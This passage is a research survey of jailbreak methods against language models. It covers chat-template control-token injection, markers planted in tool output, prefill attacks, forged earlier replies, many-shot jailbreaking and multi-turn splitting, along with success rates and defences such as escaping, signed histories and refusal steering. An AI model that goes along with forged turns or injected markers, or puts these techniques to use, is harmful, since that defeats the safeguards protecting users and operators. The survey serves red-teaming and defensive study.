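Pasting template text into a message can do more than confuse a model. If the server turns the typed markers into real control tokens, one message becomes several. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, compare this to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the database runs them. In the notation used for ChatBug, the attacker's single user message is

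$$m = m_1 \oplus (e \oplus b \oplus r_a) \oplus a \oplus (e \oplus b \oplus r_u) \oplus m_2$$

where $a$ is a reply that the model never wrote. In the Canberra example, a user could type the first question as $m_1$, "Sydney" as $a$, and the question about distance as $m_2$, with markers in between. The application's message list would show one user message. After the server applied the template, the model would receive two user messages with an assistant message between them, and the tokens would be identical to those of a real conversation in which it had answered "Sydney". No amount of training could teach a model to detect the forgery from such a stream, because there is nothing in it to detect.

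The attacker thus gets a fabricated history even through an interface that doesn't permit one. Meng and colleagues, however, measured their success rates through developer interfaces, where a client can supply the false assistant messages directly. With the false history in place, the better of their two attacks succeeded at the first attempt on 65.4% of AdvBench instructions with Llama-3.1-8B and 52.8% with GPT-4o. These figures don't measure how many public chat boxes would let someone type in a false history.

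An attacker needs to know the template, but keeping it secret is a weak defence for a product built on an open model. Within ten queries, Meng and colleagues could tell with about 90% accuracy which of two published templates a model used. Switching to a new template can make a model less helpful. When they retrained Gemma-2-2B on 10,000 examples in Llama-3's format, its score on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 41.2 to 28.8.

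An attacker can also deliver the same forgery through a tool. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) planted instructions in tool output and wrapped them in the target model's own system and user markers. Across six open-weight models, the average ASR rose from 5.2% for plain-text injections to 32.1% on AgentDojo, and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. For gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.3% to 51.4% on AgentDojo. The ASR hardly changed on InjecAgent for Grok-2, whose template barely separates the roles, perhaps because its markers give injected text little authority.

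Markers from another model's template sometimes worked too. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o's ASR rose from 6.4% with plain text to 40.1% with markers from gpt-oss, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's never exceeded 10.3% with any of seven borrowed templates. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's template, so the gpt-oss markers may have matched its real control tokens or may only have resembled them. If they only resembled them, the attack is another example of role confusion caused by imitating style.

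### What filtering can and cannot stop

A server can prevent false turns because a control token is distinct from the text that spells it. When a user types the name of a begin marker, the tokenizer, which is the software that converts text to tokens, turns that string into either the single control token or several ordinary tokens for its letters and punctuation. Jiang and colleagues show the second outcome with ChatML's begin marker, which the Llama-2 and Mistral tokenizers split into pieces because it is not in their vocabularies.

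Escaping produces that outcome on purpose. The server converts each message's content to tokens with control tokens disabled, then adds the real control tokens itself. Filtering deletes the typed markers instead, which is simpler but corrupts legitimate questions about chat templates. Either way, the content of a message can no longer end that message. The server has to do this for tool output and uploaded documents as well as user input, or the agent attack remains possible.

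When Zhu and colleagues filtered out control tokens, their attack's average ASR across four models fell from 62.0% to 26.4%, slightly below the rate for plain requests. They also found that an attacker with access to an open model's weights can get around such a filter. Chang and colleagues similarly found that, in tool output, slightly misspelled markers that a fixed filter would miss still did better than plain text. Escaping therefore guarantees that the token stream has the right number of messages with the right labels, but only training or detection can address the risk that the model treats a lookalike marker as real.

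In Chang and colleagues' tests, two commercial and open-source injection detectors lowered the attack success rate, but each removed the whole tool output whenever it raised an alarm, so the agent often could not finish the user's task.

Jiang and colleagues tried three defences on Vicuna. Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse examples of the attacks. The other two defences take less compute. One adds a safety reminder to the prompt, and the other, SafeDecoding, changes how the software picks tokens so that unsafe ones become less likely. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness in conversation.

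| Defence on Vicuna-7B | ASR, control tokens removed | ASR, overflow with a stock opening | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.4% | 6.28 |
| Safety reminder | 16.3% | 63.3% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 90.0% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 2.6% | 23.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.02 |

The successful defence lowered performance from 6.28 to 6.02, as Jiang and colleagues stress, but the two defences that failed lowered it by about as much. The trade-off also looks unstable. In further runs that mixed in ordinary examples, one model finished at 6.36, above the undefended score, with an overflow ASR of 17.3%, and another finished at 5.26 with an ASR of 50.6%. These results all come from one small model released in 2023, tested with new requests but the same kinds of attack it had trained against. Shen and colleagues propose training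 on many different templates instead, which might generalise better, but they have not tested this.

### Which deployments are exposed

| Deployment | Can the sender remove or alter the template? | Can typed markers create false turns? |
|---|---|---|
| Model run from downloaded weights | Yes | Yes |
| Raw completion interface | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model behind a hosted chat box | No | Yes, unless the host escapes or filters them |
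| Closed model behind a chat box | No | Only if the sender knows the markers and the host leaves them active |
| Agent that reads web pages or files | No | Yes, if the markers are known and tool output goes in unescaped |

The first row matters least for security, even though most of the high success rates come from it. Someone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, so breaking the template gives them little extra power. The result is still a useful warning to the developer that the refusals are shallow.

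The practical risk is greatest for hosted open-weight models, because their templates are public and their users are untrusted. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that Poe and HuggingChat passed control tokens typed by users straight to the model. On Poe, their attack raised the ASR for Llama-3.1-405B from 13.6% to 94.1%. They think the method cannot be used on chatbots built on closed models, because outsiders do not know the control tokens. That may not hold where a company has published the format of a related model, since borrowed templates worked on GPT-4o.

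A red team working with the operator can check directly whether message text can produce real control tokens. It can put the spelling of a control marker into a harmless message, run the message through the product's own software, and look at the resulting token IDs. If the ID of a real control token appears inside the content, the product has a flaw that its developers should fix in the server, even if the model refuses harmful requests.

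## What changes when an attacker writes the assistant's messages?

Escaping control tokens stops a chatbot's user from faking a turn inside a message. But an API customer can often directly write the start of the target model's reply, a whole earlier reply, or hundreds of earlier replies.

Assistant text strongly influences a model, even though developers give it little or no authority, because the model continues an assistant message instead of answering it as it would a user message. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that the assistant text in training is usually the model's own output, which developers reward for being helpful and harmless, while user text may contain anything. Training therefore widens the difference, since the model gets plenty of practice at refusing users but very little at departing from what it has already said.

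### Writing the start of the reply

Prefill is the shortest of these attacks. It has the same effect as message overflow but uses an interface that permits it. Normally the model writes the first words of its reply, and safety training makes it very likely to refuse there. If a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, a plain request gets past it about once in a hundred attempts. With prefill, the attacker writes the opening instead, so that 99% refusal rate no longer applies. The model can still refuse, but only partway through a reply that has already begun to comply.

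Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They used 23 strategies for writing the opening of the model's reply, with five versions of each, for a total of 115 openings per request. A copy of Google's Gemma 3 without its safeguards wrote most of these openings. Two guard models scored the replies without seeing the openings, and a reply counted as a success only if both rated it as seriously harmful. As a control, the researchers sent each request 115 times without an opening.

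On the large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and on over 90% with Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. For nearly every model, close to 100% of requests succeeded with at least one of the 115 openings. Even without prefill, 83% of requests to DeepSeek-R1 succeeded at least once in 115 attempts. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant. No general strategy succeeded on more than about 32% of requests to it, but 75% of requests succeeded with at least one opening, so the number of attempts an attacker can make matters a great deal even for prefill.

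The wording of the opening also mattered. A generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, averaged over six models. Agreement that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%, and openings that imitated an internal system message or policy succeeded on 73.7%. A red team therefore learns little about prefill from the failure of one stock phrase. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

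Successful attacks are harder to count in reasoning models. When the attacker's opening was placed at the start of the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and several others often wrote the harmful content in the reasoning, then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues scored these cases as successes because the reasoning tended to contain well-organised instructions. A judge who read only the final answer would have scored them as refusals.

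gpt-oss-120b mostly rejected openings placed in its reasoning, with an ASR of 25% across all the strategies. But when the attacker left the reasoning empty and put the opening in the final answer, the ASR was at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning made the model less capable, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%, depending on the strategy. Struppek and colleagues note that many harmful requests need factual recall more than reasoning. They also wrote an opening specifically for gpt-oss that kept the reasoning stage, and it succeeded on 92.2% of requests while costing only 4.8 points in mathematics.

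These rates depend on automated judges, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The requests were also fairly general, so the results are weaker evidence about cases where an expert needs help with a difficult technical step.

### Restoring a refusal partway through

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, studied how a model's activations change as a prefill gets longer. They translated the activations into words from the model's vocabulary and measured how strongly they pointed towards refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" and towards harm words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened with each added token. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen with harmless requests, but the harm signal was still above that level. The model apparently still represents the request as harmful after its tendency to refuse has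 faded.

Their defence, J-Anchor, puts the refusal signal back while the model runs, with no retraining. It first reads both signals at the assistant's role token, before any of the attacker's words. If both are low, it leaves the request alone. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal, which in simplified form is

$$z^{\star} = \rho \, \max(z_R, z_H)$$

where $z_R$ and $z_H$ are the refusal and harm signals, measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and $\rho$ is a strength setting of 2 or 3. Suppose the refusal signal starts at 2 and the harm signal at 3, with $\rho = 3$. The target is then 9, and if the refusal signal has dropped to 1 at some token of the prefill, J-Anchor adds the missing 8. It steps in again if the signal drops below its starting level while the model writes its own continuation.

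Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor on four small open models, with a short fixed opening and with 500 tokens of a harmful reply. These are the success rates on the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, one of their three sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Short opening | With J-Anchor | 500-token opening | With J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
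| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose from 11.7% to 17.0%, Gemma's rose from 22.7% to 26.7%, and Llama's rose by about one percentage point. Without the check that leaves harmless requests alone, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 87% to 43%.

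For three of the models, there is good evidence that the method works because of the refusal signal. Pushing their activations in random directions instead left between 34% and 81% of the attacks working. On Gemma, random pushes cut the attack success rate to 0.3%, almost as low as the real method did, so the result there may only show that this model is easy to disrupt.

### Inventing an earlier reply

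An attacker can fabricate the earlier conversation and still leave the model to write its entire new reply. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a very simple version from Microsoft, the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker sends a history in which the user raises a sensitive subject and the assistant discusses it, says it is ready to give details, and asks whether the user wants them. The target model never wrote that assistant message. The user's last message is just a yes.

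In a harmless example, a false assistant message might mention Sydney and offer to give its distance from Canberra. A user who answers "yes" has not explicitly asked for anything. The request is in the assistant's offer, and the assistant would have to go back on that offer to refuse.

Russinovich and Salem tried the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, one for each kind of forbidden content, and checked the outputs by hand. Sixteen of the models produced forbidden content for at least some tasks. OpenAI's o1 did so for six, and both Llama 3.1 models did so for all 11. The other two models, the older Llama-2 versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, refused all 11.

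The scoring was lenient, because an attack needed only one success in five trials to count. If the trials were independent, an attack that a model refuses four times out of five would still succeed on about two-thirds of tasks. Russinovich and Salem report that most tasks worked on the first trial, which limits how much the scoring exaggerates the results. The lack of a control is a bigger problem. The 11 tasks included a profane rant about inflation and a description of a fight, which some models might well write if simply asked, but the results include no plain requests. Meng and colleagues' success rates for false dialogue are more reliable, since they count only first attempts.

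All these models are now old. The attack worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in nearly every task, but Anthropic retired that model in February 2026. Microsoft has added the attack to its PyRIT toolkit, so a red team can easily repeat the test on a newer model.

### Inventing a long run of replies

Many-shot jailbreaking fills the conversation with fake exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. Just as a list of English words with their French translations will get a model to translate the next word without any instruction, a list of harmful questions with compliant answers can get it to comply with the next one.

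The effect grows predictably with the number of false exchanges, which researchers call shots. They measure it with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when the model finds a given text probable. Ackerman and Panickssery report that Anil and colleagues, who described the attack in 2024, found a power law across several models and kinds of jailbreak. If $n$ is the number of shots, the NLL of the harmful reply follows

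$$\text{NLL}(n) \approx C \, n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the model and the data. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as many shots would halve the NLL. That is a large change, because the NLL is a logarithm. When the average per token falls from 2 to 1, a ten-token reply becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and tested two defences against it. The first was to fine-tune the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of them ordinary chats and others many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer. The second was to remove genuine role markers from the user's text, so that the attacker had to invent substitutes such as a bracketed "Assistant". The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate, with 100 replies per cell. The longest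 attacks had 48 shots, or 28 for the third set of questions.

| Pattern in the false exchanges | No shots | 4 shots | Longest attack | Longest, after fine-tuning | Longest, markers stripped only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 2% | 42% | 96% | 0% | 73% |
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 5% | 4% | 44% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 1% | 6% | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 1% | 3% | 21% | 4% | 0% |

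Four fake exchanges were often enough to make the model rude, but they barely affected its answers to harmful questions. A test with only a few exchanges could easily miss the weakness that appears at 48.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack at every length tested. Stripping the markers worked just as well for harmful questions but poorly for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the results overstate how well stripping works, because a model this small may fail to recognise the invented markers as a dialogue, whereas a larger model might recognise them.

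Ackerman and Panickssery's results contradict those of Anil and colleagues, who found that such defences only delayed the attack. Their defended model started from a safer level, but $\alpha$ stayed the same, so enough extra shots would still succeed. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve, though not completely everywhere, and they credit the invented markers in their training data. For the first set of harmful questions, they project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens.

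That was four times the length they could test, but it is short by current standards. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 accepts a million tokens, enough for about 8,000 exchanges of the same length. The company also allows up to 100,000 messages in a single request. Only a test that long can show whether a modern model's defences hold throughout, and the evidence from one 8-billion-parameter model is far from enough.

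After the fine-tuning, the model refused fewer harmless requests, and its scores for conversation and for learning from examples did not change significantly. In long ordinary chats, however, both automated judges chose the original model's replies more often, Claude by 53% to 22% and GPT-4 by 53% to 18%.

### Can a model tell that it did not write the words?

A model that recognised a forged message could disregard it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster video games. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. Then they wrote the opposite answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier assistant message, and observed what the model did next. Afterwards they asked it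 whether someone else had written any of the assistant text.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified forged text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never flagged its own text as forged. Forged earlier messages were the hardest for it to identify. With a more detailed question and other help, it identified as many as 95% of the forgeries in its reasoning.

Detecting a forgery and resisting it were largely separate. When the forged text was the start of a reply, Claude Opus 4.5 continued it in 28% of trials but identified it as forged when asked. When the forged text was an earlier message, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of trials without identifying the message as foreign. In further experiments, an unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected resistance. A red team should therefore measure resistance directly, since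 a model's answer to "did you write this?" is a poor guide to whether it will go along with the forged text.

If a fabricated history is the attack, a model's noticing the fabrication is a legitimate defence, and the success rate already accounts for it. If the tester uses the history only to put the model in a certain situation, noticing the fabrication spoils the measurement. For example, one kind of safety test shows a model a record in which it has apparently begun to misbehave and checks whether it continues. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of those records, so it might stop because it recognises a test, and behave differently in a conversation it had really conducted.

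A model can judge a message to be forged because of trivial clues. The Inspect framework inserted hidden tags into assistant messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its answer. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having written almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

### Keeping or signing the history

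Fabricated history depends on the client supplying the earlier messages, so Russinovich and Salem propose that the server store each conversation and accept only new user messages. They point out that storing every chat for every user would be expensive. Anthropic's message threads work roughly as they propose, but they are optional, so a client can still send the whole message list, including invented turns.

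Alternatively, the server can let the client keep the history but sign each reply. When the server sends a reply, it returns a code with it, computed from the reply, the preceding messages and a secret key. The client sends the code back with the conversation, and the server computes it again. If someone has changed "Canberra" to "Sydney", the codes don't match and the server rejects the request. The code has to cover the preceding messages because otherwise an attacker could move a genuine "yes, I can help with that" from a harmless conversation into a harmful one.

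Both methods would also block legitimate uses of client-written assistant messages, such as worked examples. If a server makes an exception for unsigned messages, attackers can use it too. Neither method helps when the model itself wrote the earlier replies, or when a user pastes an invented dialogue into an ordinary message.

Anthropic checks whether the conversation before a thinking block has been edited. This comes close to a signed history, but it protects only the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, the check is meant to stop distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Such a person could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2, but on several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since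 August 31, 2026.

Checking thinking blocks does not prevent fabricated history. A client can choose to have the affected blocks dropped, and the server then accepts the edited conversation. If a conversation contains no thinking blocks, the server has nothing to compare. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains how to add a turn from another provider's model, so the client can still supply earlier assistant messages. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, warns that enforcement depends on the provider that serves the request.

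### The withdrawal of prefill

Anthropic restricts prefill, in which the caller writes the start of the assistant's next reply, more firmly than it restricts caller-written assistant messages earlier in the conversation. It used to recommend prefill, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a "powerful technique" for setting the format of an answer or keeping a character consistent. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, a request that ends with a prefilled assistant message returns a 400 error. Anthropic suggests using structured outputs or system prompt instructions instead. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also reject prefill.

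The release note gives no reason for the change, safety or otherwise. The change also disrupted some legitimate software. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a coding tool failed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 after several minutes of work. According to the error message, the conversation had to end with a user message, and the user suspected that the tool had left an unfinished assistant message at the end.

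The withdrawal of prefill removes only the shortest of the three attack methods. A Context Compliance Attack ends with the user's "yes" and a many-shot attack ends with the user's question, so both end with a user message, as the server requires. A red team testing a recent Claude model can skip prefill, but it should still test invented earlier assistant replies.

### Why none of this binds someone who runs the model

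These remedies all depend on a server between the user and the model. A person who has downloaded the weights writes the token stream directly, so no server stores or signs the history or rejects a conversation that ends with an assistant message. They can also switch off J-Anchor, which changes the model's activations as it runs, or leave role markers in place. A company that hosts an open-weight model can impose all these controls on its customers, though many don't. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefill through OpenRouter.

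Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model, so that the model rejects any history without a valid signature. That would be harder to bypass than a check on a server, but someone with the weights could remove it with further training.

Training a model to refuse even after a compliant opening is the most promising option, because the defense is part of the weights and remains wherever the model is run. The developer trains the model on replies that begin badly and then recover, so that it learns to refuse at any point, not just in the first few words. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning does this for a long run of false exchanges. gpt-oss resisted openings placed in its reasoning, which suggests that training can help against prefill too, although its final answers remained almost completely vulnerable.

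Such training makes an attack harder but can't guarantee protection, since the attacker can also retrain the model. Struppek and colleagues compared prefill with versions of three models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Those versions gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests, roughly the same as prefill when a request counted as a success if any of the openings worked. GPT-5.2, used to judge the answers, chose the prefilled ones in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but more often chose those from the edited weights for both Qwen3-Next models. For an attacker who already has the weights, prefill is therefore mostly a convenience, since it takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the model.

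## Does the same request succeed more often when spread over several turns?

A fabricated history includes replies the target never wrote, and it spreads a request over several messages. Anyone with a chat box can spread out a request, without special access. Multi-turn attacks often have far higher success rates than single prompts, but they usually differ in more than format. The attack in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% in one, but its attacker also revised its approach after each reply. When Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, repeated a refused request with only small changes of wording, success on four models rose by just 2 to 6 percentage points over asking once.

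To find out how splitting a request over several turns affects the result, a tester has to send the same words in one message and in several. For example, the two questions in the Canberra conversation could be sent together or separately. The two versions would still differ slightly, because the multi-turn version also includes the target's replies, so the answer "Canberra" would come before the question about distance.

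### The same text, whole or in pieces

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, used a word-substitution cipher to compare single-turn and multi-turn prompts containing nearly the same text. The prompt lists pairs of words and then gives an instruction in code. In their harmless example, "build an interesting birdhouse" stands for "write an academic paper". The single-turn version puts the list, the coded instruction and some directions for answering into one message. The multi-turn version splits this text into several messages, with one word pair in each and the coded instruction at the end, and the target replies to each message. Some prompts also told the target to write its answer in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. The researchers used ciphers because uncoded requests had almost never worked in early trials,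 in either format.

In one study, 382 cases were run once each on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the replies were labelled by hand. On average, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one turn and 24.1% in several, which looks like a small advantage for several turns.

The results differ considerably between models. Among the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only in a single turn. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only in a single turn, and none worked only over several turns.

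The averages hide this because they subtract one kind of disagreement from the other. Out of $n$ attacks, let $n_B$ be the number that work in both formats, $n_M$ the number that work only in several turns, and $n_S$ the number that work only in one. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{multi}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{single}} = \frac{n_M - n_S}{n}, \qquad \text{asymmetry} = \frac{n_M + n_S}{n_B + n_M + n_S}$$

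Suppose that out of 100 attacks, 10 work in both formats, 10 work only when spread over several turns, and 10 work only in a single turn. Both formats then have a 20% success rate, but 20 of the 30 attacks that work at all depend on the format, and a team that tested only one format would miss 10 of the 30. Averaging over models also cancels differences, because the format that succeeds more often is not the same for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

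In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) turned this into a definition. They pair each input with a version that has the same meaning but a different structure, and call a model safe across the pair only if a safe response to one version guarantees a safe response to the other. The model in the example fails this test for 20 of its 100 pairs, although its two success rates are equal. To test for this property, the group built a larger dataset of 4,136 harmful instructions, each with six versions, one for each combination of three output-language settings and single-turn or multi-turn delivery.

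A single run per format can't establish the property, though, because models answer partly at random. If every attack had an even chance of working in either format, a quarter would work in both, half in exactly one and a quarter in neither. The asymmetry would be two-thirds even though format had no effect. The 50% total for Claude 3 Opus is therefore weak evidence by itself. The lopsided split is stronger evidence, but the published percentages match 5 and 1 attacks out of 12. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the single runs, but argue that noise is unlikely to explain everything when the split is clearly lopsided for several models.

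Part of the disagreement comes from models failing to follow the multi-turn version, which requires them to remember word pairs sent one message at a time. Six of the eight models understood the request less often in that version. GPT-4 understood 77.1% of requests in one turn and 58.6% in several, while GPT-3.5 understood only 25.0% and 16.7%. Among requests that a model understood, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time in one turn and 36.1% in several. Because these two rates cover different sets of attacks, a better comparison uses only attacks that a model understood in both formats. Nearly all the remaining differences in outcome among these came from attacks that succeeded only in several turns.

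The advantage of using several turns was also much larger when the answer had to be in a Caesar cipher. Among requests the models understood, several turns raised the success rate from 38.6% to 54.1% with the cipher and from 22.9% to 26.7% without it. This study's evidence for an advantage therefore comes largely from an unusual task given to models that are now long out of date.

### Human conversations rewritten as one prompt

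Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did the reverse, using the M2S method to turn each of the 537 successful human attacks in MHJ into a single prompt. M2S has three fixed templates, which arrange the user's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list, or a list inside a short Python program. Each template includes an instruction for the target to answer the items in order, and omits the earlier assistant replies.

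GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. The researchers chose that threshold because it best matched the labels of two human experts.

| Target | Original turns | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python list | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
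| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5 points comes from the last column, which gives the single prompt three attempts and the original conversation one. Individually, six of the twelve conversions did better than the original turns and six did worse, for an average gain of under two points. The outcome depended more on the target model than on the template. All three templates raised the success rate on Mistral-7B and lowered it on Llama-3-70B.

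On two other collections of multi-turn attacks, CoSafe and ATTACK_600, single prompts did somewhat better. The Python list outperformed the original turns on all four models in both, and in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three collections. Its instructions also require a complete answer to every item, which the original conversations did not necessarily do, and this may account for some of the gain.

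These results are more surprising than they first look, because every MHJ conversation had already worked over several turns, and nobody had checked whether it would work as a list. But two features of the test favour the single prompt. First, messages replayed over several turns may not fit the new target's replies, a problem a list avoids because it is sent all at once. Second, Ha and colleagues scored only the last reply of each original conversation, whereas the reply to a list contains answers to all the questions. If a target gave a harmful answer in the third turn but refused in the last, the multi-turn version would count as a failure.

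The single prompts also produced a smaller share of replies with the maximum harm score in ten of the twelve conversions on MHJ. On GPT-4o-mini, the share fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, plausibly because a target answering six questions in one reply gives each less space than it would have given the last question alone. A team that counts any harmful answer may therefore find the two formats about equally effective, while one that counts only detailed instructions finds several turns more effective.

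Some tactics should need several turns to work. Telling a model to carry on from its refusal makes little sense before it has refused, and Ha and colleagues list this tactic among those that become less effective in a single prompt. The evidence for this is very weak. Across the tactic's 18 appearances, converting the conversation to a single prompt lowered the score from high to zero in one case and raised it from near zero to high in two. Ha and colleagues have better evidence that other tactics become more effective in a single prompt. With irrelevant extra instructions, meant to distract the model, the score went from near zero to high in 12 of 39 appearances and the other way in one.

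### The same dialogue with and without role labels

In the studies described so far, the target wrote any earlier replies itself. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, tested dialogues in which the attacker wrote those replies too. An attacker model writes a system message, a few alternating user and assistant messages, and a final request, and the client sends the full transcript to the target. A judge scores the target's reply from 0 to 5, and the better dialogues serve as examples for the next attempt. The search allows up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful goals.

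To see how much the format mattered, the researchers sent each dialogue in three ways: the last message alone, the whole conversation flattened into one user message, and the original transcript with its role labels. The table gives the share of goals that scored at least 4, which means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with modest extra work.

| Target | Last message only | Flattened dialogue | Role-labelled dialogue |
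|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 72% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Average | 37.5% | 73.5% | 97.5% |

At the maximum score of 5, the averages were 9.0%, 29.0% and 90.0%, so the labels seem to matter most for the worst answers. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from how the conversation is organised rather than from its content. They suggest that a model which appears to have accepted a premise in earlier turns would have to contradict itself to refuse.

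That explanation fits other evidence on fabricated histories, but this test exaggerates the effect because the search chose dialogues using role labels, the format that did better. Suppose that any dialogue has a 10% chance of working with role labels and, independently, a 10% chance of working without them. After 100 attempts with labels, the search will almost certainly find a dialogue that works, but that dialogue still has only a 10% chance of working without labels. The comparison would then show success rates of about 100% with labels and 10% without, even though neither format is better.

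The real dialogues were far more robust than that, since nearly three-quarters still worked when flattened. But selection clearly contributed to the score in the last column, where the figures are the same as the search's own results at this threshold. On gpt-oss-120b, the search had reached 40% of the goals after 10 attempts each and needed the full 100 to reach 90%. When the researchers replayed dialogues with their labels intact on open models other than the one they were developed on, success averaged 46% over the twelve pairings. Moving a dialogue to another model therefore lowered success by about 51 points, twice as much as flattening it on the original model.

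Another problem is that the "direct" test in the first column apparently sent a reworded request instead of the original. In the same paper, plain requests to gpt-oss-120b never reached a score of 4, yet the last message alone did so for 48% of the goals. These figures would contradict each other if both tests had sent the same request. The likely explanation is that the attacker model ends each dialogue with a reworded request designed to follow naturally from the conversation, and at least one of its templates forbids copying the goal word for word.

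On that reading, new wording raised success on gpt-oss-120b from 0% to 48%, the surrounding text added 24 points, and the role labels added another 18. The labels contributed the least at this threshold, and selection inflates even that contribution, although the paper presents them as the decisive factor. At the maximum score they added more, raising success on this model from 38% to 74%.

Besides reducing the number of turns, flattening moved the system message into the user's message, where a model that respects the instruction hierarchy gives it less authority, and turned the forged assistant replies into text that the user appeared to be quoting. Any of these changes could have lowered the success rate. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, both guided the search and scored the final results, so the search would have kept dialogues whose answers the judge overrated, and no human checked the scores.

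### Replaying the dialogues on closed models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then took 40 dialogues that had earned the maximum score on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to five commercial models.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

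This avoids part of the selection problem, because none of these models took part in the search. The 70.0% success rate against GPT-5 is high for attacks that a small open model wrote against a different target. It does not show how often such attacks work in general, though, because the 40 dialogues were the strongest the search had found. The search reached the maximum score for only 36 of its 50 goals, so some goals presumably supplied more than one dialogue.

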